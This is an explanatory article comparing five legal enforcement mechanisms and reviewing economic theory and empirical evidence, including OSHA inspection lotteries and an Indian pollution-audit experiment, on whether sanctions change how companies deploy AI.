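# Which enforcement mechanisms change how companies deploy AI: evidence from privacy, medical, employment and AI law

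## Five ways to enforce a rule, and what counts as a change in behavior

An enforcement mechanism is a legal way to impose consequences for breaking a rule. Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly use mechanisms they built for older industries. The five that matter most are labor complaints, licensing, criminal penalties, private lawsuits and agency audits. A company that faces one of them can change how it uses AI or change only its paperwork.

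New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day under its law on AI hiring tools, but state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used a permit suspension rather than a fine to stop the robotaxi company Cruise from running cars without a safety driver. The suspension took effect immediately, according to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

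Both rules bind deployers, meaning companies that put an AI system into use, whether or not they built it. An employer that screens applicants with software it bought is a deployer. A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops the most capable general-purpose models and usually deploys them as well. An ordinary deployer tends to have a workplace, local customers and a regulator that knew its industry before AI arrived. A frontier company may have none of these where its model does harm.

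### The five mechanisms

Licensing takes up two rows below, because a license for a person and a permit for a product work quite differently.

| Mechanism | Who starts a case | Who decides | Sanction | Who must see the violation | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor complaint | Worker, job applicant, union or whistleblower | Labor agency, then a court if talks fail | Settlement, back pay, fine | The worker or applicant | Months to a year |
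| License for a person | Patient or client, hospital, insurer, another agency | Licensing board | Reprimand, probation, loss of license | Someone who deals with the practitioner | About three years, less for an emergency suspension |
| Permit for a product or operation | The company, by applying; later the regulator | Regulator | Refusal, suspension, withdrawal | The regulator, from incidents and company data | Days or weeks for a suspension |
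| Criminal penalty | Police or prosecutors, often after the company reports itself | Criminal court, or prosecutors through a settlement | Fine, prison for individuals, compulsory compliance program | Prosecutors, with proof that satisfies a criminal court | Several years |
| Private suit | The person harmed | Court, or the parties by settling | Damages, court order | The person harmed, who must tie the harm to the company | Months, or more than two years with a trial |
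| Agency audit | The agency, on its own schedule or after a tip | The agency, subject to appeal | Fine, order to correct or stop | An inspector or outside auditor | Up to six months for a workplace inspection, years for some privacy cases |

A labor complaint is a report by a worker, job applicant, union or whistleblower that prompts an authority to act. In the United States, people who suspect discrimination at work file a "charge" with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a federal agency. According to the EEOC's *What You Can Expect After You File a Charge*, the agency notifies the employer within 10 days and may offer mediation, which usually takes less than three months. Otherwise it investigates, which takes about 10 months on average. If it finds a likely violation, it seeks a settlement, and if that fails, government lawyers decide whether to sue. If it cannot determine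 whether the employer broke the law, it gives the worker a notice of the right to sue. A worker needs that notice to sue in federal court over race, sex or disability discrimination, so filing a charge is also a required first step toward a private suit.

Complaint-based enforcement depends on someone suspecting a violation soon after it happens. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) accepts confidential complaints from workers and their representatives, but it cannot penalize incidents more than six months old. A worker can see that a saw is missing its guard, but a job applicant filtered out by software may get a form rejection and never learn that software played a part.

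Under licensing of people, a board grants permission to practice a profession and can suspend or withdraw it. Medicine has the best records. California's medical board received 9,707 complaints about physicians in 2024–25, of which 6,265 came from members of the public and 727 through channels such as legally required reports from hospitals and insurers, according to the Medical Board of California's *Annual Report 2024-2025*. The next year, complaints rose to about 12,000. The board revoked 40 licenses that year, accepted the surrender of 90 and issued 118 public reprimands, and the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026) gives an average of 1,131 days from complaint to final outcome for cases that went through every stage. The board can act faster when it fears for patients' safety, and it obtained 30 interim suspension orders in 2024–25. Licensing has a narrow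 reach over AI because a doctor who relies on a bad diagnostic model can lose a license, but the model's developer doesn't hold one.

Under a permit system, a company needs the regulator's permission before it sells or operates, and the regulator can later withdraw that permission. The California DMV can suspend a permit immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, and the company gets the permit back only after it meets the department's conditions. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit eleven days after receiving the full crash video, according to the dates in the order on file at the state's utilities commission (CPUC 2023). Delay therefore hurts the company, unlike under the other mechanisms in the table. A company with a suspended permit loses business every day until it satisfies the regulator, while a company facing a lawsuit or prosecution normally keeps operating during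 the case and so benefits if it moves slowly.

Criminal penalties are the heaviest sanction, and companies rarely face them. US federal courts sentenced 110 organizations in fiscal year 2025, mostly for environmental crimes and fraud, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. The Commission's *Sentenced Organization Size* shows that 65.7% had fewer than 50 employees and 19.4% had 1,000 or more. Judges ordered a compliance program in 18 of the 110 cases and cut the fine in 23 because the organization could not pay it, according to the Commission's *Chapter Eight Sentencing Components for Sentenced Organizations*.

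Outsiders rarely witness the bribery of foreign officials, and the same would be true of many AI violations, so bribery cases give an idea of how prosecutors might fare against them. The OECD (2014), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, analyzed 427 sanctions against individuals and companies. Sanctions imposed in 2013 came an average of 7.3 years after the last criminal act. Defendants had reported themselves in 31% of all the cases, while whistleblowers who went straight to the authorities accounted for 2%. The figures are old, and they leave out cases that the authorities never found or never finished. The OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world’s largest economies are combatting* (2026) reports that sixteen of the countries that signed its anti-bribery convention still have not reported a single conviction or sanction.

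A private suit is a civil claim by the people harmed, brought under tort law (the general law of wrongful injury) or under a statute that gives individuals a right to sue. Across the 355,243 federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, the median time from filing to close was 15.6 months, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. A single Florida district raised that figure by closing 148,428 of the cases at a median of 47.7 months. The median was 7.7 months in the Northern District of California and 5.6 in the Southern District of New York. Only 1,462 cases nationwide reached trial, about four in a thousand, and their median was 30.7 months. Nearly every suit ends in a settlement, a dismissal or an early ruling, so a company's lawyers have to weigh the cost of settling far more often than a jury's verdict.

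An agency audit is an inspection or document check by a public authority, or by an outside auditor whose report the law requires. It is the only route that doesn't require someone outside the company to notice something first, though many audits do start that way. Complaints, injuries and referrals prompted 16,311 of the 30,273 inspections that OSHA carried out in fiscal year 2025, and the agency planned the other 13,962 itself. OSHA has six months from a violation to issue a citation and propose a penalty. Staffing limits how many audits an agency can carry out. Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026), citing a government watchdog, reports that OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025.

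Privacy regulators usually act more slowly. Cross-border investigations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, have often taken years, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. New EU rules set a limit of 15 months, with 12 more for complex cases, but Arthur Cox (2025) notes that they apply only from 2 April 2027. The GDPR also allows much quicker action in an emergency. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to limit their processing of Italian users' data, on the same day it received a reply from them that it judged entirely unsatisfactory (*Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). DeepSeek had no license that could be revoked, and the companies had told the authority that they did not operate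 in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

So a stop order can result from a document check as well as from a permit system, and the five mechanisms overlap in other ways too. Complaints can trigger inspections, and a closed EEOC file can lead to a lawsuit. When a study attributes a change in behavior to one mechanism, two were often involved.

### What counts as a change

Economists and criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, a sanction's effect on the company that received it, from general deterrence, its effect on other companies that learn of it. When the California board reprimands a surgeon, specific deterrence is whatever that surgeon does differently afterwards, and general deterrence is whatever other surgeons do differently once they hear about it. When there are few cases and many companies, most deterrence has to be general. General deterrence is also much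 harder to measure, because those other companies have received no sanction that a researcher could count. Some sanctions don't depend on deterrence. A surgeon who loses a license, or a robotaxi company that loses a permit, can no longer operate lawfully, whether or not they want to change.

Paper compliance means producing the required document or notice without changing the conduct the rule aims at. Four possible outcomes form a ladder, with paper compliance stuck on the lowest rung. Take an employer whose software ranks job applicants and unfairly marks down older ones:

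1. Document produced. The employer publishes an audit of the software, or adds a notice to its job advertisements.
2. Feature changed. It removes the input that stands in for age, or has a recruiter review every rejection.
3. Product withdrawn. It stops using the software.
4. Harm reduced. Fewer qualified older applicants lose out.

A company need not reach these outcomes in order. Changing a feature may reduce the harm without the company withdrawing the system. Withdrawal may not reduce the harm at all if the employer goes back to a manager with the same prejudice, or if applicants face the same software at the next firm. Documents are also useful, because an auditor can hardly check a system that nobody has described. But they are the cheapest outcome for a company to produce and the easiest for a researcher to count, so the evidence is concentrated on them.

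Counts of sanctions can mislead in the same way. The Medical Board of California issued 179 citations and fines in 2024–25 and 609 in 2025–26, but 569 of the 609 were for failed audits of continuing medical education, the courses doctors must take to stay current. Revocations rose only from 37 to 40. Doctors who now keep better course records won't necessarily treat patients any better.

### Where the evidence comes from

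Most AI laws are too new to have produced much evidence, so it has to come from older fields of law. Privacy law is the closest because regulators already apply it to AI. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation* (Sun, 2026) counts more than 1,825 entries on privacy, data protection and cybersecurity across 133 jurisdictions in a global tracker of AI regulation, against roughly 240 on copyright and fewer than 180 on competition law. The entries include new rules and guidance as well as enforcement, so they measure regulatory activity rather than its effect. Sun attributes privacy law's lead to the large amounts of personal data that AI systems process and to the regulators and powers that were already in place.

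Agencies that enforce employment law handle thousands of complaints and inspections a year, which leaves enough records for statistics, and hiring is one of the decisions that companies now hand to AI. Medicine is useful because a single treatment can fall under product approval, professional licensing and malpractice suits at once, and researchers can study each. None of the three fields is a perfect stand-in for AI. A doctor has one career to protect, while a software company can drop a product and launch another. An inspector can spot a blocked fire exit but may not be able to see bias that appears only across ten thousand of a model's decisions.

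Studies differ in how well they separate the effect of enforcement from other influences. In a randomized experiment, researchers or an agency randomly choose which companies get an inspection or a warning letter, so any later difference between the groups comes from that treatment or from chance. In a natural experiment, researchers compare similar firms that happened to face different laws or timing, such as firms in neighboring states when only one state raised its penalty. A case history follows one company through one enforcement action. It can show the order of events in detail, but not what the company would have done without the action.

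Where stronger evidence is missing, researchers often rely on weaker designs. Observational studies compare companies as they are and adjust for known differences, but the comparison can still mislead. For example, more than half of OSHA's inspections follow a complaint, an injury or a referral, so inspected workplaces will look more dangerous than the rest even if every inspection makes them safer. Compliance counts record how many companies produced what a law demands, which is usually the lowest level of behavior change. Surveys and interviews collect what staff believe influences their employer, but staff may not know or may prefer to give a flattering answer. Economic theory can predict which mechanism should work and under what conditions, but data are needed to show whether those conditions hold.

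## What economic theory predicts for each mechanism

Economists usually treat breaking a rule as a business decision like any other. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from the offense than from spending the same time and money on something else. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as robbery, and later economists applied it to companies. A company that cares only about its average profit obeys a rule when

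*probability of a sanction × size of the sanction > gain from breaking the rule.*

The expected penalty is the probability of a fine multiplied by its size. Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping a safety test, but doing so carries a 5% risk of a $100 million fine. The expected penalty is $5 million, so skipping the test pays. The authorities could change that by raising the fine above $200 million or the risk above 10%.

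Catching more offenders takes inspectors, prosecutors and court time, while a larger fine costs almost nothing to write into law. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few. Legislators rarely go that far. Statutes usually cap fines, a company can't pay more than it owns, and Becker suggested that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. He also noted a common belief among judges that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, that is true only if offenders enjoy risk, and it isn't obvious that company boards do.

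*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of research on pollution rules, applies the condition to a whole industry. If an agency inspects each firm with probability *a* and fines violators *D*, a firm whose compliance cost is *c* complies when *c* ≤ *a* × *D*, so the compliance rate is the share of firms with costs at or below *a* × *D*. A bigger fine changes the behavior only of firms whose costs lie between the old and new values of *a* × *D*. Heyes also stresses that once a firm has decided to violate, the extent of the violation depends on how steeply the penalty rises with it. A flat fine gives a company that is already violating the rule no reason to limit the violation.

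### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a company has $50 billion in annual revenue and can gain $100 million by breaking a rule.

| Sanction | Cost to the company | The same sum as company revenue | Deters if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $1 million | 10.5 minutes | Never |
| Fine of 3% of annual turnover | $1.5 billion | 11 days | 6.7% |
| 30 days' exclusion from a market worth 10% of revenue | About $411 million in lost revenue | 3 days | 24% |

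The $1 million fine would not deter the company from seeking a $100 million gain, even if it were certain to pay. Making it hand back the gain as well would deter it only if the authorities caught it more than 99% of the time. How a law counts violations can matter more than its stated maximum fine. New York City's hiring law allows $1,500 per violation per day, so the city would need to impose almost 67,000 of these daily penalties to reach $100 million.

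Deterrence depends just as much on what a company gains by breaking the rule, which outsiders rarely know. If the gain were $500 million, the turnover-based fine would deter the company only if its chance of being fined were above one in three. If reaching the market before a rival were worth more than $1.5 billion, the fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be fined.

The last row of the table overstates how well exclusion deters because it counts lost revenue rather than lost profit. A company that can't sell also saves the cost of serving its customers. If it would have kept 50 cents of each dollar, 30 days' exclusion costs it about $205 million and deters only if the probability of exclusion is above 49%. If it would have kept less than about 24 cents, exclusion costs less than the $100 million gain and can't deter even if it is certain. Exclusion can also cost more,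 because some customers won't come back and a regulator can keep a permit suspended until the company meets its conditions. Ninety days at 50 cents on the dollar would cost about $616 million and lower the threshold to 16%.

### Who knows the risk, who can pay and who will sue

Becker's condition specifies how large a sanction must be, but not who should impose it or whether they should act before or after someone is harmed. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; final version 1984) compares lawsuits after an accident (liability) with safety rules that a public authority enforces (regulation). It identifies four factors that should decide between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

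Lawsuits leave the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense when the company understands the danger better than officials do. A safety rule makes more sense when officials know more, for example because they collect accident reports from a whole industry. With AI, often nobody has all the relevant information. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which the developer knows a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The firms that adapt the model are often smaller and less technically capable. A company that uses the adapted model, such as a bank, knows the setting but may never hear about the weaknesses, and some risks appear only once someone has combined the parts. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole burden on one of these companies makes it liable for matters beyond its knowledge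 and control. If they are right, requiring developers to pass documents down the chain is useful even when it doesn't change what the developers themselves do.

A company cannot pay more than it has, which limits how much any monetary sanction can deter it. For example, a start-up with $20 million in assets might sell a medical chatbot that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up can lose at most $20 million, so its own expected loss is only $200,000. It would therefore not spend $1 million on a test that removed the danger, even though the test would prevent $10 million of expected harm. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it would owe. A company with hundreds of billions in assets is also judgment-proof if its product could do trillions of dollars of harm.

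Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof. Heyes cites evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins that large US corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries that own very little. Lawmakers can respond by holding the parent company liable, by refusing to let underfunded firms operate, or by making insurance compulsory. With compulsory insurance, companies keep their incentive to take care if insurers can see how careful each one is and charge careless ones more. If insurers can't see this, full coverage removes what little incentive a company had left.

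The chance of a suit depends mostly on what victims know. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that the victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, so a right to sue puts that knowledge to use. Public authorities have the advantage where victims can't easily tell who harmed them, because finding the offender may require expensive databases, or force that the state does not want private citizens to use. This reasoning clearly favors public enforcement when a job applicant isn't told that software rejected them.

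Courts could make up for violations that go unpunished by making larger awards. If one violation in ten leads to a sanction, a sanction of ten times the harm makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. Courts don't seem to do this. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, cite a study by Mark Cohen of corporate sentences in US federal courts, which found that monetary sanctions for large harms roughly equaled the harm. Sanctions of that size are enough to deter violations only if the authorities catch every violator, or if settlements and damage to reputation make up the difference.

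A lawsuit costs nothing until someone is harmed, while a permit office has to pay to examine every applicant, including the safe ones. Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents belong mainly to the courts, and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct controls. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, then built a formal model in which each system falls short alone, because regulators don't know enough about the risk and companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. In the model, using both is generally better than relying on either.

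The next table extends Shavell's tests from lawsuits and safety rules to all five mechanisms, with licensing again split into two rows.

| Mechanism | Who must understand the risk | If the company cannot pay | Chance that a case starts | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor complaint | The worker, at least enough to be suspicious | Fines and back pay lose force | High for visible hazards, low for hidden software decisions | Low until a complaint arrives |
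| License for a person | The licensing board | Loss of the license still works | Depends on patients, clients and colleagues | Moderate, spread over the whole profession |
| Permit for a product or operation | The regulator, before launch | Refusal or suspension still works | High at launch, because the company must apply | High, since safe applicants need review too |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecutors, after the event | Prison still works | Low | High per case, because of the standard of proof |
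| Private suit | The company, when it chooses precautions | Damages lose force | Low when harm is spread thinly or hard to trace | Nothing until harm occurs, then high |
| Agency audit | The inspector | Fines lose force, but a stop order still works | The agency decides | Every inspection costs money, violation or not |

By these tests, a permit looks strong against a company that can't pay damages and weak against a danger the regulator doesn't understand. Private suits have nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

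Audits don't need a tip from outside, but companies can prepare for them. In a 1993 model by Heyes, firms can invest in being hard to inspect, for instance by adding clean but useless sections to a plant so that inspectors are less likely to sample the dirty ones. More frequent inspections or stiffer penalties make that investment more attractive and can increase pollution, while more thorough inspections make it less attractive. Heyes therefore recommends fewer but more thorough inspections than earlier models implied. An AI company could do something similar by documenting a compliant version of its system that few customers use. An auditor who read only the documents would be measuring compliance on paper rather than in the version most customers use.

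### Why prison and a lost permit differ from a fine

A corporate fine falls on shareholders, and it changes conduct only if they and their managers can pass the pressure on to whoever makes the risky decision. In Segerson and Tietenberg's model of a firm and its environmental manager, if the firm can see how careful the manager is and adjust pay to match, fining the firm has the same effect as fining the manager. Fining both for the full damage would produce too much caution.

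That result depends on pay that responds to conduct, which many firms can't arrange. The damage may appear only after the manager has left, a union contract may fix the salary, or the fine may be far more than the firm could recover from one person's earnings. If pay can't reflect the manager's care, but the manager can still demand more money for a riskier post, penalizing the manager works but penalizing only the firm does not. If pay responds to neither the manager's choices nor the firm's, the law needs penalties on both. Decisions to release an AI model probably fall into one of these two cases, since the harm may surface long after the team that approved the release has moved on.

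Prison has a role where a statutory cap or the limited assets of the people involved keep fines too low. Segerson and Tietenberg compared two rules for imposing it. Imprisoning people after any accident, however careful they were, produces the right level of care only if the loss of reputation is large enough. Imprisoning them only when their care fell below a set standard can work without that condition, and if the rule works perfectly, nobody goes to prison. Under this second rule, the necessary sentence depends on how much a person gains from being careless and on the chance of conviction, not on the size of the damage. When they wrote, the US Clean Water Act already allowed up to a year in prison for a first negligent violation.

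A company can pay an executive extra for accepting the risk of prison, but it can't serve the sentence for them. However, US federal courts sentence so few organizations that an executive at a large AI company may reasonably put the chance of prosecution close to zero, in which case the expected penalty is small even if the sentence is severe.

Becker's analysis of prison also explains why losing a permit costs a larger company more. The same prison term costs more to a person who could earn more outside, because part of the cost is lost earnings. A suspension similarly costs a company the sales it would have made. A company with $5 billion of annual sales in a market loses a hundred times as much revenue from a 30-day suspension as a company with $50 million. Legislators therefore don't have to guess the right penalty amount in advance or raise it as the industry grows.

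Suspension is a weaker deterrent for a company that earns little in the market concerned. Becker observed that a fine mostly transfers money, while nearly every other punishment also imposes costs on third parties. If hospitals depend on an AI system, for example, suspending it also disrupts their work. A regulator that hesitates for that reason lowers the probability of punishment in Becker's condition, and a company that expects the hesitation has less to fear than the permit's terms suggest.

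### Harsh sanctions, concealment and self-reporting

Larger sanctions may lead companies to hide more. Heyes gives the example of oil tanker captains, who stop reporting spills if the coast guard punishes spills too heavily, so cleanup starts late. He also describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a firm that reports a failed pollution-control machine has to repair it. If the fine for the failure itself is too high, no firm reports and more machines stay broken. Firms can also spend money on lawyers instead of compliance. In a model by Kambhu that Heyes summarizes, a stricter standard makes it worthwhile for violators to fight penalties harder, and their pollution rises as a result.

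Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how an authority can keep a heavy sanction and still encourage companies to report their own violations. If a company has a 10% chance of paying the $1.5 billion fine from the example, its expected penalty is $150 million. The authority can let any company that reports its own violation pay slightly less than $150 million, for certain. A company that has already broken the rule then expects to pay less by reporting. A company that is still deciding whether to break it faces almost the same expected penalty, so the discount barely weakens deterrence. The authority saves the cost of detecting the violations that companies report, and companies that dislike risk benefit from paying a certain amount instead of risking the full fine.

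The lower the chance of detection, the larger the discount must be. If that chance is 1%, a company would report only if it had to pay less than $15 million, much less than the $100 million it gained. Self-reporting therefore can't replace inspectors, because without a credible chance that someone else will find the violation, an authority can attract reports only by forgiving almost all of the penalty.

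Part of the chance that a violation is discovered comes from workers who might report it, but the incentives for them are less developed. Angelucci and Han note that corporate reporting schemes often reduce the company's sanction and protect employees who took part in the wrongdoing. Schemes for employees who report are rare, and those that exist have no systematic rule for what then happens to the company. This may be one reason why so few of the bribery cases in the OECD's analysis started with a whistleblower who went to the authorities. Labor complaints may also matter beyond the cases they start, because a company has more reason to report a violation promptly if any engineer might report it first.

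### Why companies comply when the expected penalty is tiny

Evidence from pollution control is the hardest to reconcile with Becker's condition. Winston Harrington, an economist, published a model in 1988 to explain why firms obeyed pollution rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barely enforced. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, set out the puzzle, now called the Harrington paradox. The EPA rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalty for those it did pursue was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms still complied a significant part of the time. Heyes gives Connecticut as a typical case. In an average year the state issued notices for 800 known violations and imposed 21 penalties averaging $221, which is less than $6 per known violation.

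The records overstated compliance because agencies counted a plant as compliant unless they had shown otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 US government report, which estimated that only 3% of the plants listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Another early study estimated that 65% of industrial sources were in violation, but only 11% of the time, with excess emissions of about 10% of the standard. That is much less compliance than the official statistics showed, but still far more than a $6 penalty can explain.

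Harrington's own explanation was targeting, in which the agency sorts firms by their record at the last inspection. A firm with a good record pays nothing when inspectors catch it in a violation, but it moves to a strict group, where violators pay the maximum fine and firms can return to the lenient group by complying. A firm in the strict group may comply to avoid the fine and return to the lenient group, even when the fine alone would not outweigh the cost of complying. Firms then comply much of the time, although the agency collects little or nothing in fines.

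Heyes and Rickman describe a similar bargain across several rules. Suppose a firm must obey two rules, compliance with each costs 15, and the maximum fine for breaking each is 10. If the agency punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules, because each fine is less than the cost of complying. If the agency instead offers to overlook one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, and to punish both if the firm refuses, the firm compares a cost of 15 with fines of 20 and accepts. It then obeys one rule instead of neither. The same offer would reduce compliance by a firm whose costs were below 10 per rule, because that firm would have obeyed both rules without it.

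Targeting may explain less than Harrington's model suggests. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's result depends heavily on his assumptions that all firms are identical and that the agency knows their compliance costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory, where participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and a simple model of imperfect reasoning fitted the results. Under targeting, an agency lets some known violators off because leniency now leads to more compliance later, and Heyes also warns that private suits against those violators could reduce compliance.

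Companies may also obey the law to protect their reputations. If customers, investors or employees would punish a company for a known violation, the total penalty is larger than the fine. Regulators have tried to use this by publishing firms' records, as the United States does with its inventory of toxic releases. This pressure depends on people learning about the violation and being able to switch to another company. A business that buys AI software can switch suppliers, but the people that software screens for a job or a loan usually can't, and they may not know which product was used.

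Norms are the explanation furthest from Becker's. Heyes reports that statistical models of self-reporting usually predict some reporting even with every enforcement variable set to zero, so some firms seem to report honestly out of habit or principle. He cites John Scholz's argument that people comply more readily when those around them do, which would favor short bursts of intense enforcement to shift a whole industry. He also cites Bruno Frey, who argues that coercion can erode people's willingness to do the right thing unprompted, which would be a reason for regulators to use it cautiously. Choosing between these arguments requires evidence on how firms respond to inspections and warning letters.

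## Randomized experiments with inspections, audits and warning letters

Agencies that can't inspect every workplace sometimes choose which to inspect at random, which lets researchers measure the effect of inspections. California's safety regulator did this with some workplaces in high-injury industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that had no such inspection. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4% relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or that more of them closed.

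The regulator picked workplaces to inspect at random, but the comparison group was not chosen at random. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn, so they chose single-site firms in the same industry and region with at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. CLEAR, a US Department of Labor program that rates research, therefore calls the paper's evidence "moderate" rather than strong, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. The estimate is also imprecise, since the true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 18%.

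### The federal lottery

OSHA ran a much larger lottery. Each year from 2001 to 2010, it used injury rates to list the most dangerous workplaces in hazardous industries. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones to inspect. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, summarizes the results for 13,251 workplaces, mostly in manufacturing, transport and nursing care. In the year of the lottery and the three years after it, the selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work than the others. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces, so the researchers estimated that an actual inspection reduced these injuries by 4%. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical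 significance.

Much of the gap between this effect of 3 or 4% and California's, which is more than twice as large, arises because many workplaces that the software passed over were inspected later. The published version of the study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), counts these late inspections. Four years after the lottery, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces picked and 28% of those passed over. Averaged over the whole period, the difference was about 50 percentage points, so comparing the two groups captures only about half the effect of an inspection. In this version, the picked workplaces had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries, and dividing by 0.5 gives 7%. The researchers' own estimate is 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson,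 Levine and Toffel, 2024) presents this figure and California's 9.4% as consistent.

The close match is partly luck. The California study used all workers' compensation claims at single-site firms, some with as few as ten employees. The federal study used only injuries that led to days off work, mostly at sites with at least 40 employees, and some of those sites belonged to larger companies. California's range of 2% to 18% is also wide enough to include the federal study's 4%. In both studies, inspections reduced injuries, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

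Employers in the federal study reported their own injuries, so some of the improvement could have come from inspected firms recording fewer of their accidents. Johnson and colleagues checked this by excluding every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for poor injury records. The estimated reduction rose slightly, to 4.0%, whereas one would expect it to shrink if bad records explained the result.

They also looked for general deterrence. Workplaces just above the injury rate that put them on an OSHA list were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected within two years than workplaces just below it. Among workplaces that weren't inspected, injuries were no lower above the cutoff than below it, and the most precise of these comparisons is consistent with a fall of at most about 4%. But OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs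 usually changed from year to year. The result therefore doesn't show how companies respond to a threat they know about, for example through publicity about another firm's violations.

The improvement seems to have come from the visit itself. An OSHA inspector walks through the site, discusses any violations with managers and explains how a good safety program works. If the inspector finds violations, a citation and usually a fine follow a few weeks later. Neither lottery can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of fearing another fine. Inspections look cheap for the harm they prevent. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs society about $53,500, so preventing 2.4 of them saves roughly $128,000, while each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Those figures leave out what employers spent on fixing hazards.

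### When the audited company pays the auditor

OSHA inspectors work for the government, but many laws require a company to hire a private auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme there has required plants with high pollution potential to pay for a yearly emissions audit and send the report to the state regulator.

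To check these audits, the researchers sent independent engineering colleges to some of the plants that stayed under this scheme throughout the two-year experiment. Toward the end of the second year, the colleges repeated the auditors' readings at the same places soon after their visits. Auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed 59% over it. Auditors had also reported 73% of their particle readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19% of the repeat readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

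Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit. Proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. Gujarat already had rules that should have prevented this. Auditors needed new certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to act on and gave them little more than a formal review, so plants and auditors complied only on paper.

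The experiment covered 473 plants, and about half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real sampling.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
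- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to around 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at plants where the central fund paid their fee than at their other plants. Better auditors moving to the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

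About six months after the final audits, plants in the reformed group were also polluting less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

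The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in less than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. By making audits more honest, the reform raised the probability of detection for every plant, but it raised the expected penalty, in Becker's sense, mainly for plants far over the limit and little for those slightly over it.

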